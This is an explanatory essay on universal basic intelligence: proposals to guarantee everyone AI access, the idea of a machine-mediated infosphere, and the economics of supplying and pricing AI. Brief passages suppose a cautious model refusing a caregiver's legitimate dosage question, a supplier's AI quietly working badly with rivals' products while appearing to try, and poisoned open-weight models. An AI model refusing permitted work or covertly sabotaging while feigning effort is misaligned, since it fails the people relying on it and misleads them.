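# Universal basic intelligence and the post-human infosphere: long-run futures in which AI capability is available to everyone

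## What is meant by universal basic intelligence and a post-human infosphere

Universal basic intelligence is the proposal that every person should have a guaranteed minimum of useful AI capability, roughly as many countries try to give everyone electricity or schooling. In a country that adopted it, a woman who runs a small laundry would have an AI that costs her little or nothing. She could ask it whether the hospital has overcharged her for her mother's stay, or whether her lease lets the landlord raise the rent in March. Overnight, it could read every published trial on her mother's illness and summarize them in two pages she can follow. Because it is an AI agent (a system that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps on someone's behalf), she could also tell it to get the bill corrected. Her agent would write to the hospital's agent, which would check with the insurer's, and by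 morning the three would have agreed on a sum and she would have a one-line message about it.

A society would have a post-human infosphere if most of its messages, records and decisions passed between machines in this way. No such society exists today, and the idea is speculation about where widespread AI might eventually lead. A society could get there without guaranteeing anyone anything. Universal basic intelligence, which also does not exist today, is a policy proposal with a short history and several names.

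### How the proposal got its names

Universal basic intelligence is modeled on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. In May 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wondered on the *All-In* podcast whether there might be something better to give people than cash. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* transcribes the passage. Altman suggested "Universal Basic Compute", in which everybody would get a slice of the computing capacity that runs GPT-7, a model OpenAI had not built. People could use their slice, resell it, or donate it to cancer research. This was more a musing than a plan, and Altman said "I wonder" three times while describing it. Earlier in the interview he had said that OpenAI could not yet offer its GPT-4-level technology to free users because it cost too much to run.

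That December Emad Mostaque proposed a different version of the idea. Mostaque had founded Stability AI, the company that released the image generator Stable Diffusion, and had since started a project called the Intelligent Internet. In *Emad Mostaque on the Intelligent Internet and Universal Basic AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described AI as infrastructure that should be available to everyone, and called this "universal basic AI". His host, Nathan Labenz, called it "universal basic intelligence", and the two names mean the same thing. Mostaque worried about who would own the AI that becomes a child's best friend, and whether anyone could see how it was built. He proposed a system with three layers. National or international "hyper nodes" would keep bodies of common knowledge and do the large training runs; smaller nodes would adapt the models to particular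 fields, mainly health care and education; and each person would have an assistant running on their own device.

According to Labenz, Mostaque thinks existing models could already dramatically improve most people's lives if people could access them, trust them and adapt them to local circumstances. The interview includes no measurements to support this claim. Labenz also told listeners that he intended to buy a few of the crypto tokens Mostaque planned to use to fund the project. Mostaque put the odds of AI destroying humanity at about 50%, but thought the odds of ruin without AI were probably worse. He presented well-built AI for everyone partly as a way to improve humanity's chances.

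Altman returned to the subject briefly in February 2025, in his essay *Three Observations*. He listed a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth among the "strange-sounding ideas" to which OpenAI was open, alongside the alternative of simply continuing to drive down the cost of intelligence. He estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI was falling about tenfold every twelve months. If that went on for long enough, a guaranteed ration of today's AI would be a guarantee of something nearly free. But Altman also worried that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and it is much less clear that low prices alone would prevent that.

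In an April 2025 interview with Jules Terpak, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued that access to intelligence could partly replace money. Windows Central covered the interview in *Microsoft's AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman says we won't need "hard dollars" in the AI era*. Under what the article calls "universal basic provision", AI would provide, free of charge, much of the knowledge and help that people now pay for, so they could get by on a smaller income. Suleyman conceded that they would still need cash for physical goods. *What Is Universal Basic AI?* (Gattupalli, 2025) frames the proposal in terms of rights rather than economics. It argues that as the gap between biological and synthetic intelligence widens, every individual will need a "sovereign AI companion" working for their own flourishing, and should have a human right to one.

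The most ambitious version so far dates from June 2026, when *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) set out three goals for OpenAI, where Jakub Pachocki is chief scientist. One was to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the cognitive work that people can do. The others were an automated AI researcher and faster economic growth with widely shared gains. Altman and Pachocki thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by about March 2028, but they gave no date or design for the personal AGI, which is only a company's stated aim.

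One family of proposals goes by half a dozen names, and the proposals do not all guarantee the same thing. Universal basic intelligence, or universal basic AI, guarantees everyone a useful level of AI capability, however it is supplied. Universal basic compute guarantees a share of computing capacity for running AI, which the holder may use, sell or give away. Universal basic capital guarantees a share in the ownership of capital and in its income, which a person could hold without ever using AI.

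Most of these proposals come from people who sell AI or were raising money to build it. That is a reason to examine exactly what each proposal would provide, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

### Infosphere and posthuman

The economist Kenneth Boulding used the word "infosphere" in *Economics as a Science* (1970) to mean everything that goes in and out of conversation, books, broadcasts, speeches and lessons, plus what people learn by observing the world themselves. In 1971, a reviewer in *Time* magazine used it for the smog of clichés from journalism, advertising and government. The futurist Alvin Toffler used it in *The Third Wave* (1980), where he wrote that the infosphere of industrial society had consisted mainly of the post office, the telephone and the mass media, and that people were now adding a new layer to it.

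The philosopher Luciano Floridi gave "infosphere" its present meaning. He has written that he coined the word on the model of "biosphere", but Boulding and Toffler used it earlier. *A look into the future impact of ICT on our lives* (2007) defines the infosphere as the whole informational environment, made up of all the entities in it, their properties, and their interactions and relations with one another. It is larger than the internet because it includes paper files and spoken words. Its entities include both human and non-human agents, so software can take part in Floridi's infosphere, whereas Boulding's was something people made and took in.

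Floridi's essay forecast that the line between online and offline would disappear and that people would become "inforgs", connected informational organisms living among artificial ones. He expected them to hand over memories, decisions and routine tasks to artificial agents. For example, a new fridge would inherit its owner's tastes from the old one and deal with the supermarket's website. He also predicted that the digital divide would become a chasm between insiders and outsiders within every society, as well as between rich and poor countries. This prediction came close to the case for universal basic intelligence long before anyone proposed it, because people without agents would be shut out if everyone else communicated through theirs.

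Floridi also uses the term "ontological friction" for the effort it takes to produce, obtain, process and pass on information in a given environment. He puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where a perfectly successful firewall scores 1. He expected friction to fall generally, but with AI agents it could fall for machines and rise for people. The three agents that settled the hospital bill processed one another's messages in seconds, while the laundry owner might have to read a record thousands of lines long to find out why she still owes what she does.

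"Posthuman" has an even less settled meaning. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, granted that the word often causes more confusion than clarity and that other authors use it to mean something completely different. He defined a posthuman as a being with at least one "posthuman capacity", meaning a general capacity far above the maximum that any current human could reach without new technology. The capacities he considered were staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling. Someone who is still vigorous at 170 would qualify. A laundry owner with a very good AI assistant probably would not, since the extra capacity belongs to the assistant, though the question would be hard to answer if she and the machine were closely enough connected.

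"Post-human infosphere" is not an established term in any field. Here it means an infosphere in which most messages, records and decisions pass between machines. "Post-human" describes this traffic. People still want things, give instructions and live with the results, and they need not be posthuman in Bostrom's sense. The word "most" is loose. Computers already exchange enormous numbers of automatic messages that no person reads, so by message count we may already have passed the threshold. A more telling measure is whether people have any part in decisions such as who gets a loan or a job interview and what a hospital charges.

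### Access, capability, ownership and control

"AI for everyone" can mean four things, and a society can spread each of them widely or leave it with a few people.

- **Access** is whether a person can use AI at all, and on what terms.
- **Capability** is how strong the AI is that she can reach, both in itself and next to the frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time.
- **Ownership** is who holds the machines and the models, and so who gets the income from them.
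- **Control** is who decides what the machines do and refuse to do, and who can alter them or switch them off.

It is easy to assume that these go together. Two invented cases show that they need not.

Suppose first that one company gives every adult free and equal use of the best model in the world. Access is universal, and nobody outside the company can use a stronger AI than anybody else. But the company owns the data centres and the model, decides which requests the model will refuse, and can end the arrangement by changing its terms of service. If it did, the laundry owner would immediately lose the AI that keeps her books, gives her legal advice and deals with the hospital for her, and she would own nothing that could replace it.

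Now suppose instead that she runs an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters so that other people can run and change it, on a computer in the back room. She owns the computer, she can adapt the model as she likes, and no company can cut her off. But the insurer on the other side of the hospital bill rents a frontier model, and she may lose the dispute because hers is less capable. She also may not be able to tell whether she should switch her model off. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, Mostaque complained that some of the most downloaded open-weight models come without their training data, so nobody outside knows what is in them, and he worried that someone could poison such a model in a way its users could not detect.

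The proposals look rather different once the four things are apart:

| Proposal | Access | Capability | Ownership | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic compute (Altman, 2024) | Everyone | A slice of a future model's capacity | A slice that holders can resell; owner of the hardware unstated | Unstated |
| Universal basic AI (Mostaque, 2024) | Everyone | About that of existing models, to begin with | Open-source models and largely open data | Local, on the user's own device |
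| Compute budget (Altman, 2025) | Everyone | Enough to "use a lot of AI" | Unstated | More for users than in the past, with more open-sourcing |
| Universal basic provision (Suleyman, 2025) | Everyone | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Personal AGI (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) | Everyone on Earth | AGI | Opportunity for a "meaningful share" of the prosperity | Users choose their purposes, with public oversight |

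All five would spread access, but they include very little about ownership, and only Mostaque's design specifies where control would physically be located. Altman and Pachocki write that a good future cannot be one in which a few institutions control "most of the capability and most of the upside", and they back an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. But a personal AGI that OpenAI runs in its own data centres would be much closer to the laundry owner's first situation than to her second, and their plan does not explain how it would avoid that.

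Some people want only some of the four things to be available to everyone. Suleyman, who would like intelligence to reach everyone, told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that publishing every new generation of frontier models would probably lead to a rapid proliferation of power. He was speaking of future models, and feared that small groups or even individuals would gain "state-like powers". He can consistently want everyone to be able to use a model but not to rebuild it. Someone who thinks the company controlling the model is the bigger danger will favour more openness, and much of the dispute about open models is over which danger is worse.

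### Singleton and multipolar world

The four things describe how AI reaches individual people. The number of independent powers at the top of the world order is a separate matter, and the vocabulary for it also comes from Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory.

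The term "singleton" covers more than world government. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, but so could a friendly superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work), if nothing else were strong enough to thwart its plans. Such a machine might only enforce background conditions like security, and people might hardly notice it in daily life. A singleton also doesn't need a ruler. If all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures came to hold basically the same values, Bostrom would count the values and their holders together as an agency, and hence as a singleton.

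That last variety has an odd consequence for universal basic intelligence. Imagine billions of personal AIs, each serving a different owner, that all came out of one company's training with the same values and all fell back on those values whenever their owners' wishes clashed. Everyone would have an AI of her own, and the world might still meet Bostrom's definition. (He does not discuss this case; it is an extension of his.)

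In a multipolar world, by contrast, two or more independent actors hold comparable power. These actors could be states or companies rather than individual people. A multipolar world is therefore different from a world of universal basic intelligence, although the two are easily confused. A few rival powers could keep their best systems for themselves and leave everyone else with very little, while a singleton could give every inhabitant a generous share of AI and could even be run by people its inhabitants elect.

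Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton, though he considered the question open. He based this on the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond, and on technologies, including AI, that might make a singleton easier to establish. A singleton could solve coordination problems between independent powers, but there would be nowhere to escape from a bad one.

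### What the scenario has to answer

The laundry owner's story took a lot for granted. Somebody had to supply her AI, which means chips, electricity and inference (running a trained model to get answers, as opposed to training it) for billions of people at a price somebody was willing to pay. Her share also had to be worth something. An AI that reads leases is a great advantage if her landlord has none, but less of one if his is better, and no amount of advice gives her the money for rent. Someone also owned the machines and earned the income from them, and it matters a good deal to her whether she was one of the owners.

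It is uncertain whether such an arrangement would last. Whoever has the most AI might use it to build still better AI and extend their lead, or cheap copies might keep allowing everyone else to catch up. The guarantee that gave her an assistant also gave one to every fraudster and to the rare person who wants to start an epidemic, so her safety depends on how hard it is to cause harm with AI compared with preventing it. Her agent also settled the bill while she slept. Once agents settle most things that way, it is unclear how much of what happens to her would still depend on what she or any other person decides.

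## How intelligence could be sold or supplied like electricity

The laundry owner gets her answers in seconds from a data centre that took years to plan and build. One company designs the processors, and others manufacture them and join them to very fast memory. A cloud company buys the processors by the tens of thousands, mounts them in racks and finds enough electricity to run and cool them. An AI company can then train a model on them and use them, or similar ones, for inference.

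Any of these steps can hold up the rest, and the main bottleneck changes over time. *Data Insights*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that the shortages in 2025 were in memory and in packaging, the step that joins memory to processor, rather than in the processors themselves. Teaching material from Stanford describes energy as the current bottleneck. It adds that usable computing grows only as fast as its slowest-growing part, so more chips don't help a company that can't get a grid connection.

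### Why large suppliers have an advantage

Training a frontier model is a large fixed cost, which the company pays whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Each use then adds a further cost, mainly for electricity and for time on expensive chips. If F is the fixed cost, q the quantity sold and c the cost per use, then

average cost = F/q + c

Suppose that training a model costs $5 billion and that inference costs $2 per million tokens. (Tokens are the chunks of text, often shorter than a word, that models read and write and that companies bill for.) A company that sells a quadrillion tokens has to recover $5 of training cost on every million, so its average cost is $7. A company that sells ten times as many has to recover only 50 cents, so its average cost is $2.50. The larger company can charge $3 and make a profit, while the smaller one would lose $4 per million tokens at that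 price. These figures are invented, but the larger company's advantage doesn't depend on them. One company usually runs the electricity wires in a district for the same reason. A second set of wires along the same streets would double the fixed cost and split the customers.

AI fits the formula less neatly than electricity does. Wires last for decades, whereas a frontier model is soon out of date and the company has to pay F again for its successor. The cost per use isn't constant either, because once the chips are full the next customer needs a new data centre. And if a developer publishes a model's parameters, any company with suitable chips can sell inference from it without paying for the training. For this reason Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, expected open-weight models to sell for little more than the cost of running them. The formula therefore favours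 having few companies that train frontier models, and is less clear about how many should sell the results. (How far open-weight models trail the frontier matters a good deal here, and a later section takes it up.)

Five very large cloud companies owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Publications* estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A newcomer competing at the frontier would probably have to raise money on a similar scale before selling much.

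### What has happened to prices

In July 2025 Altman told a conference at the US Federal Reserve that OpenAI had cut the cost of "each unit of intelligence" by more than tenfold a year for five years, a faster fall than the tenfold a year he had estimated earlier, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*. There is no agreed unit of intelligence, and researchers' estimates of its price vary widely depending on what they hold constant.

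One method is to pick a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models) and track the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks and found that the price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. The fastest declines were the most recent, and Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

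Those are prices per token, and they can overstate the saving, because many newer models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model's tokens cost half as much but it needs four times as many, it costs twice as much to use. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's price per token by the number of tokens it used on the whole test. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. The evidence was weaker for coding than for science and mathematics, because they had only 13 data points for coding and could not rule out that prices there had stayed the same or risen. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year.

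Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used a method closer to the one that statisticians use for computers, and got a much slower fall. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices, estimated a single capability score for each model from its benchmark results, and fitted the equation

log(price) = α + β × capability + δ(month)

Here β is how much price rises with capability, and the monthly change in δ is the change in price at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole fall came from better models arriving at similar prices. The index fell in 2025 but not in the first seven months of 2026. When Zhu left out six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data, the central estimate dropped to 29% a year and the interval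 included zero.

Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which is closer to what customers want to know, but could not establish whether it had fallen. The only token counts available came from a single round of measurement in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to all the earlier months. They also covered too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's 13-fold figure.

A tenfold fall is a 90% cut, so the gap between 40% a year and the other estimates is large. Some of the gap exists because the estimates measure different things. Tracking the cheapest model that passes a test shows what a buyer could save by switching every few months, while Zhu's index covers every model on sale. Customers who stayed with the same model got a price cut of only about 7% a year. But the difference in method doesn't explain the whole gap, because when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model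 above a capability threshold, its price per token still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) is closer to Zhu, finding that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, or fell by about 47% and 36% a year.

Everyone in this debate accepts that a fixed level of AI has become cheaper. But a government that budgeted for universal basic intelligence by assuming that prices would fall tenfold each year would be relying on one of the more favourable ways of measuring the decline.

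### Why the best AI can get dearer as AI gets cheaper

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running whichever model was best at the time, on the same tests, rose between 3- and 18-fold a year. This cost can rise even while the price of inference falls. In their example, inference becomes ten times cheaper but the next small gain in score takes a hundred times as much inference, so the best result costs ten times as much as before.

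This means the laundry owner may soon pay almost nothing to have an AI read her lease, because models have been able to do that for some time and keep getting cheaper. But if the insurer's AI spends all night working through ten thousand similar claims to find the argument most likely to defeat hers, matching it could cost her more every year. Many ordinary consumers could use the best models when Gundlach and colleagues wrote their paper, but the paper warns that access to the best capabilities may narrow to a smaller group of users with large budgets.

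A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the cost per task has risen because models now complete longer tasks. Frontier models cost about 3% as much as a person on tasks so long that the models succeed only half the time, and that share hasn't increased as models have improved. This is a strong argument against the idea that AI will become too expensive to compete with human workers. But people who couldn't afford to hire a person may not be able to afford AI either, since 3% of a $20,000 legal bill is still $600.

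### Intelligence on a meter

Altman said on 11 March 2026, at an infrastructure conference run by the investment company BlackRock, that he expects intelligence to be a utility like electricity or water, and that people would "buy it from us on a meter" (Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*). He wanted to "flood the world with intelligence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*). He also warned that a shortage of AI would make it available only to the rich (The Blaze, *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter*).

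That July Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, explained how the company expected to avoid such a shortage. Her *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) describes a cycle in which cheaper AI attracts more customers, whose money pays for more research and data centres, which make AI cheaper again. OpenAI had just cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost model, by 80%. Friar also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's strongest model at the time, had helped optimise the software that serves OpenAI's models, cutting serving costs by 20%. Anyone can check the price cuts, but the 20% saving is the company's own figure, and the cycle is a forecast that OpenAI needs investors to believe.

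Cheaper AI also gives people reasons to use much more of it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. The demand figure is rough because it comes from proxies such as the total number of tokens Google processes, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those come from large models. A later Epoch AI finding puts growth in capacity for agents' work at 4.6-fold over a year, which would still be less than half the apparent growth in demand.

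A supplier that can't meet demand can raise its prices or ration what it has. Epoch expects the price of tokens from large models to rise, and there are already signs of rationing. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes how Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowances faster at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, as use of its coding assistant surged. Epoch doesn't think a shortage would necessarily shut out ordinary users. Small models are improving quickly and could take over everyday work, while the largest ones go to customers who find the extra quality worth the price. The small models might well be good enough for reading a lease, but most people wouldn't get the best AI.

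At the BlackRock conference, Altman said the goal was to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", and admitted that the old phrase from the energy industry "didn't quite work". The phrase goes back to 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that the next generation would have electricity that cheap in their homes. Fuel turned out to be a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so c in the formula was low. But F/q was not low, because reactors were expensive to build and their owners had to recover that cost from the electricity they sold, which is still metered in homes.

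A company can stop metering before its costs reach zero, as many telephone companies did once an extra call cost them almost nothing. AI companies already sell flat-rate subscriptions, but as long as each answer occupies a chip that somebody else is waiting for, they have to restrain use with limits instead of per-use charges.

### What an equal share would amount to

If the world divided 100 gigawatts of AI computing, about the output of a hundred large nuclear reactors, equally among 8 billion people, each person would have 12.5 watts. That is roughly what a bright LED bulb uses, and it comes to 0.3 kilowatt-hours a day.

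To convert this into tokens, we need to know how many tokens a given amount of hardware produces and how much power it draws. Epoch's study of the compute crunch estimates token output for the 48,000 racks of Nvidia's Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025. If they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model about as capable as OpenAI's best model of August 2025, they could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text the model has to read for each answer.

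At an assumed 150 kilowatts per rack, including cooling, the 48,000 racks would draw 7.2 gigawatts, and 100 gigawatts would run about fourteen times as many. Dividing their output among 8 billion people gives the following daily shares.

| Kind of work | Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 8,000 | 3 million |
| Typical coding by agents | 25,000 | 900,000 |
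| Long sessions with agents | 128,000 | 75,000 |

If a rack really took 300 kilowatts, every figure in the last column would be half as large.

An equal share of 100 gigawatts would give everyone on Earth about as much AI as the average Meta employee used in early 2026. Epoch cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and estimates that AI wrote about a million tokens a day for each of them, if their work resembled typical coding by agents. But Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers up to $300 of tokens a day, which would pay for 5 million written tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6. On the same kind of work, the equal share would be about 4% to 18% of those amounts.

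An allowance of 12.5 watts would be generous by present standards, but the world doesn't have enough computing to provide it. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 would give each person only about 5,000 to 230,000 tokens a day. If capacity kept growing 3.4-fold a year, it would be fourteen times larger by early 2028, though this projection only extrapolates a trend and assumes that enough power and money would be available. More efficient chips could produce the same number of tokens from less than 100 gigawatts.

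The example also makes assumptions that a real scheme couldn't meet. It assumes that every chip runs at full load day and night, and that none are needed for training new models or for the businesses and governments that now do much of the buying. Demand would peak during working hours, as it does for electricity, so a supplier that promised everyone an answer at ten in the morning would need chips that stood idle at night. Anthropic's peak-hour limits are an early version of cheaper night rates for electricity. The same 12.5 watts would also produce fewer tokens from a frontier model. Epoch thinks that GPT-5.5, which was eight points ahead of Kimi K2.6 on its capability index, is considerably larger, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token.

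### Where the comparison with electricity breaks down

A kilowatt-hour is the same for a laundry as for an insurer, so the insurer can buy more electricity but not better electricity. The quality of tokens depends on the model that produces them. In July 2026, a million output tokens cost $1.20 from Luna and $12 from GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model. A guarantee of a million tokens a day would mean little unless it specified the model.

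Even for a single model, tokens are a poor measure of useful work. OpenAI reports that changing the software that manages what the model remembers between steps, but not the model itself, raised Sol's score on one set of puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its token use to a sixth. A customer billed by the token would have paid six times as much for the worse result. Friar argues that the right measure is the cost of a successful outcome, including retries and human checking. That would suit the laundry owner, but a meter can't measure the quality of the letter to the hospital.

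The quality of AI can also fall without customers noticing, whereas they can see their lights dim when a power company cuts the voltage. Scientific American mentions that the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, said the company had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Some users could have been getting less thinking for the same subscription, and an individual user would have struggled to tell the change from an unlucky answer.

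Electricity also works for everybody who is connected, whatever they want it for. A drill runs as well for a burglar as for a locksmith, and the power company doesn't know which of them is using it. An AI company's system, however, can read each request and refuse it. Most people would want it to refuse some requests, and a later section discusses whether everyone should be able to use the strongest models. But it can also refuse people who have good reasons for asking. If the laundry owner is nursing her mother at home and asks how much morphine is too much, a cautious model might refuse to tell her because the same answer could help a poisoner.

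Finally, unlike electricity, AI can serve its supplier's purposes along with the customer's. Windows Central's *Sam Altman wants to turn AI into a utility* notes that OpenAI has put advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT. Advertisements need not affect the answers they appear beside, but someone who asks her AI which boiler to buy, or whether to switch to a cheaper AI, is relying on advice from a company with an interest in her decision. People who can't afford a paid version are the most likely to depend on a free one. A supplier could also make its AI work badly with a competitor's products while appearing to do its best, which a power company can't do with electricity.

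Countries that treat electricity as a utility usually require the supplier to connect everyone in its area, and a regulator oversees its prices. Gizmodo took Altman's use of the word "utility" as a tacit admission that AI would need public subsidies as well. If governments regulated AI this way, they could check prices and interruptions much as they do for electricity. They would find it much harder to check whether an answer was the best the company could give, or whether the company had shaped it in its own interest.

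## What a guaranteed share would consist of and what it would buy

A guarantee of "intelligence" is hard to enforce unless it specifies something that a supplier can deliver and a court can order. There are four kinds of proposal so far: a free or subsidised service, a share of computing capacity that people can sell, an open system of shared models, and a personal AI that belongs to its user by right. The laundry owner could get her lease read under any of them. They differ in whether she could sell her share, who could take it away, and what she would be left with when better models came out.

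### Four designs

The free service already exists in a weak form. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's head of policy, argued for "a strong baseline for everyone". This meant useful free tools, which most of OpenAI's users already had, rather than unmediated access to the most advanced systems. Under this design, the company supplies the AI and decides when free users get a newer model. Users get nothing they can sell, and the company can change the terms. For example, in a May 2024 interview transcribed by Slashdot, Altman said with some pride that OpenAI ran no advertisements on free ChatGPT, but it now runs them.

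Paying subscribers can face unpredictable limits too. In May 2026 Google replaced a fairly predictable allowance for Gemini subscribers, about 100 prompts a day at the highest level of reasoning, with limits that vary with the difficulty of the request, the length of the conversation and the load on its servers. Google doesn't disclose how it calculates these limits, according to the Polish magazine Krytyka Polityczna's *Koniec baśni?*, and one subscriber reported reaching the limit after five prompts. A legal right to "access" that named no quantity would allow all of this. Help Net Security's *Should AI access be treated as a civil right across generations?* (2025) describes a position paper that predicts price tiers and usage caps will become lasting tools of rationing. The forecast assumes very heavy use, with each user's phone sending 60 AI requests a second at peak times.

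A government could pay for the service instead. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, proposes that the US Congress create an AI Access Fund. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified companies, and every American would get a monthly allocation to spend on any certified model. The money could come from a levy on large frontier developers' revenue or from an existing broadband fund. The laundry owner could then switch suppliers if she could tell that hers gave poor answers. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, warn that a guarantee delivered through a single provider could lock people in and weaken competition. Frazier's vouchers would avoid that. But Congress could still cut the allocation, and a fixed number of tokens would buy less and less of the best AI if its price kept rising.

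Universal basic compute differs from the free service mainly because people could sell it. Altman described holding a slice of GPT-7's capacity as owning part of the productivity. Resale would suit someone who has little use for AI this month and is behind on rent, but it might not bring in much. An equal share of 100 gigawatts would yield about 900,000 tokens a day on typical coding work, worth roughly $11 at the 2026 retail price of Kimi K2.6. An equal share of the Blackwell chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 would be worth less than $1 a day. Sellers would get less than the retail price, particularly if millions of them sold at once.

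Resale also undermines the guarantee. The people who most need cash would sell first, and they could end up selling to the insurer on the other side of the hospital bill. Altman did not say who could cancel a slice or what would happen to it when GPT-8 came out. A slice of one model's capacity would lose value as the model aged, whereas a slice of everything the company ran would keep up with the newest models. Frazier objects that one private company would control the whole arrangement. A commenter on Slashdot compared the idea to the farm lobby's support for welfare programmes that spend money on farm products.

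In Mostaque's open system of shared, specialised and personal models, nobody could sell a share, because anyone could copy the models for free. For the same reason, nobody could take away the assistant that the laundry owner ran on her own device. But somebody would have to pay to train each new generation of models. A government could do it from taxes. Mostaque's crypto scheme, "proof of beneficial compute", might have to rely on buyers like his host on The Cognitive Revolution, who wasn't hoping for a financial return. That is a fragile way to compete with companies that spend billions of dollars a quarter. If the money ran out, the laundry owner's assistant would still work as well as before, but the insurer's would keep improving.

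Gattupalli's proposal protects the holder most. Each person's AI would start at birth and build up decades of knowledge about her. She would own that history, could inspect or shut down the system, and would not lose it because a company changed its terms. The public would pay for development and deployment, so a government could still cut the funding, but it would have to do so openly. Gattupalli doesn't discuss resale, which matters most here because an insurer might pay well for an AI that had known a customer's health since infancy. He also doesn't discuss how the holder would keep up with frontier models. She would have to be able to move the accumulated memory into a better model, which is the kind of portability Lehane wants between commercial services. Gattupalli also wants processing to happen on personal devices for privacy, but a phone can't run a frontier model.

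Sharp and colleagues discuss a standard they call "universal basic agency", which could apply to any of these designs. It treats access to AI agents as what the philosopher John Rawls called a primary good, something people need whatever they want to do with their lives. Everyone would be entitled to agents good enough to be effective, even if others had stronger agents or more of them. Whether that is enough depends on what a person uses their agents for.

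### Diagnoses and disputes

If a woman's AI finds that her mother's new pills interact badly with the old ones, that information is worth just as much to her when someone else has a far better AI. The same is true of a bookkeeping lesson or a translated letter. But she and her insurer can't both win a dispute over $4,000, so a stronger AI on the insurer's side makes hers less useful even though hers hasn't changed.

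Many tasks are a bit of both. A bookkeeping lesson helps her run the laundry, but if she takes it to get into a course with twenty places, her chances depend on how much the other applicants have learned. Job applications are closer to pure contests. If fifty people apply for one job and AI improves all their letters equally, each still has on average one chance in fifty. An applicant without AI would have a worse chance, because a letter that used to look normal would now look weak beside the others.

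Economists often describe contests with a formula that Gordon Tullock used to study lobbying. If x and y are the AI resources of the two sides, the first side's chance of winning is

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how strongly resources decide the outcome. At r = 0 the contest is a coin toss whatever either side spends, and at high values of r the richer side almost always wins. If the laundry owner has 1 unit of AI and the insurer has 10, then at r = 1 the insurer wins 10/11 of the time, or 91%. At r = 0.5 we take the square root of each side's amount, so the insurer's 10 counts as about 3.2, and it wins 76% of the time.

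If a guarantee gives both sides 2 more units, she has 3 and the insurer has 12. At r = 1, the insurer's chance falls to 12/15, or 80%, and hers more than doubles, from 9% to 20%, even though the insurer received the same 2 units and is still 9 units ahead.

| Richer side's chance of winning | 1 against 10 | 3 against 12 | 3 against 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 76% | 67% | 76% |
| r = 1 | 91% | 80% | 91% |
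| r = 2 | 99% | 94% | 99% |

The last column shows how the insurer could undo the effect by buying enough to reach 30 units. The formula depends only on the ratio between the two sides, so the odds would return to what they were before.

This is also why falling prices are a poor substitute for a guarantee in contests. If AI becomes ten times cheaper and both sides spend what they did before, 1 against 10 becomes 10 against 100, and the insurer still wins 91% of the time. A guarantee adds the same amount to both sides, which narrows the ratio, but that amount has to grow with the amount of AI each side can buy. If each side gets 2 more units when the contest is 10 against 100, the insurer still wins 89% of the time.

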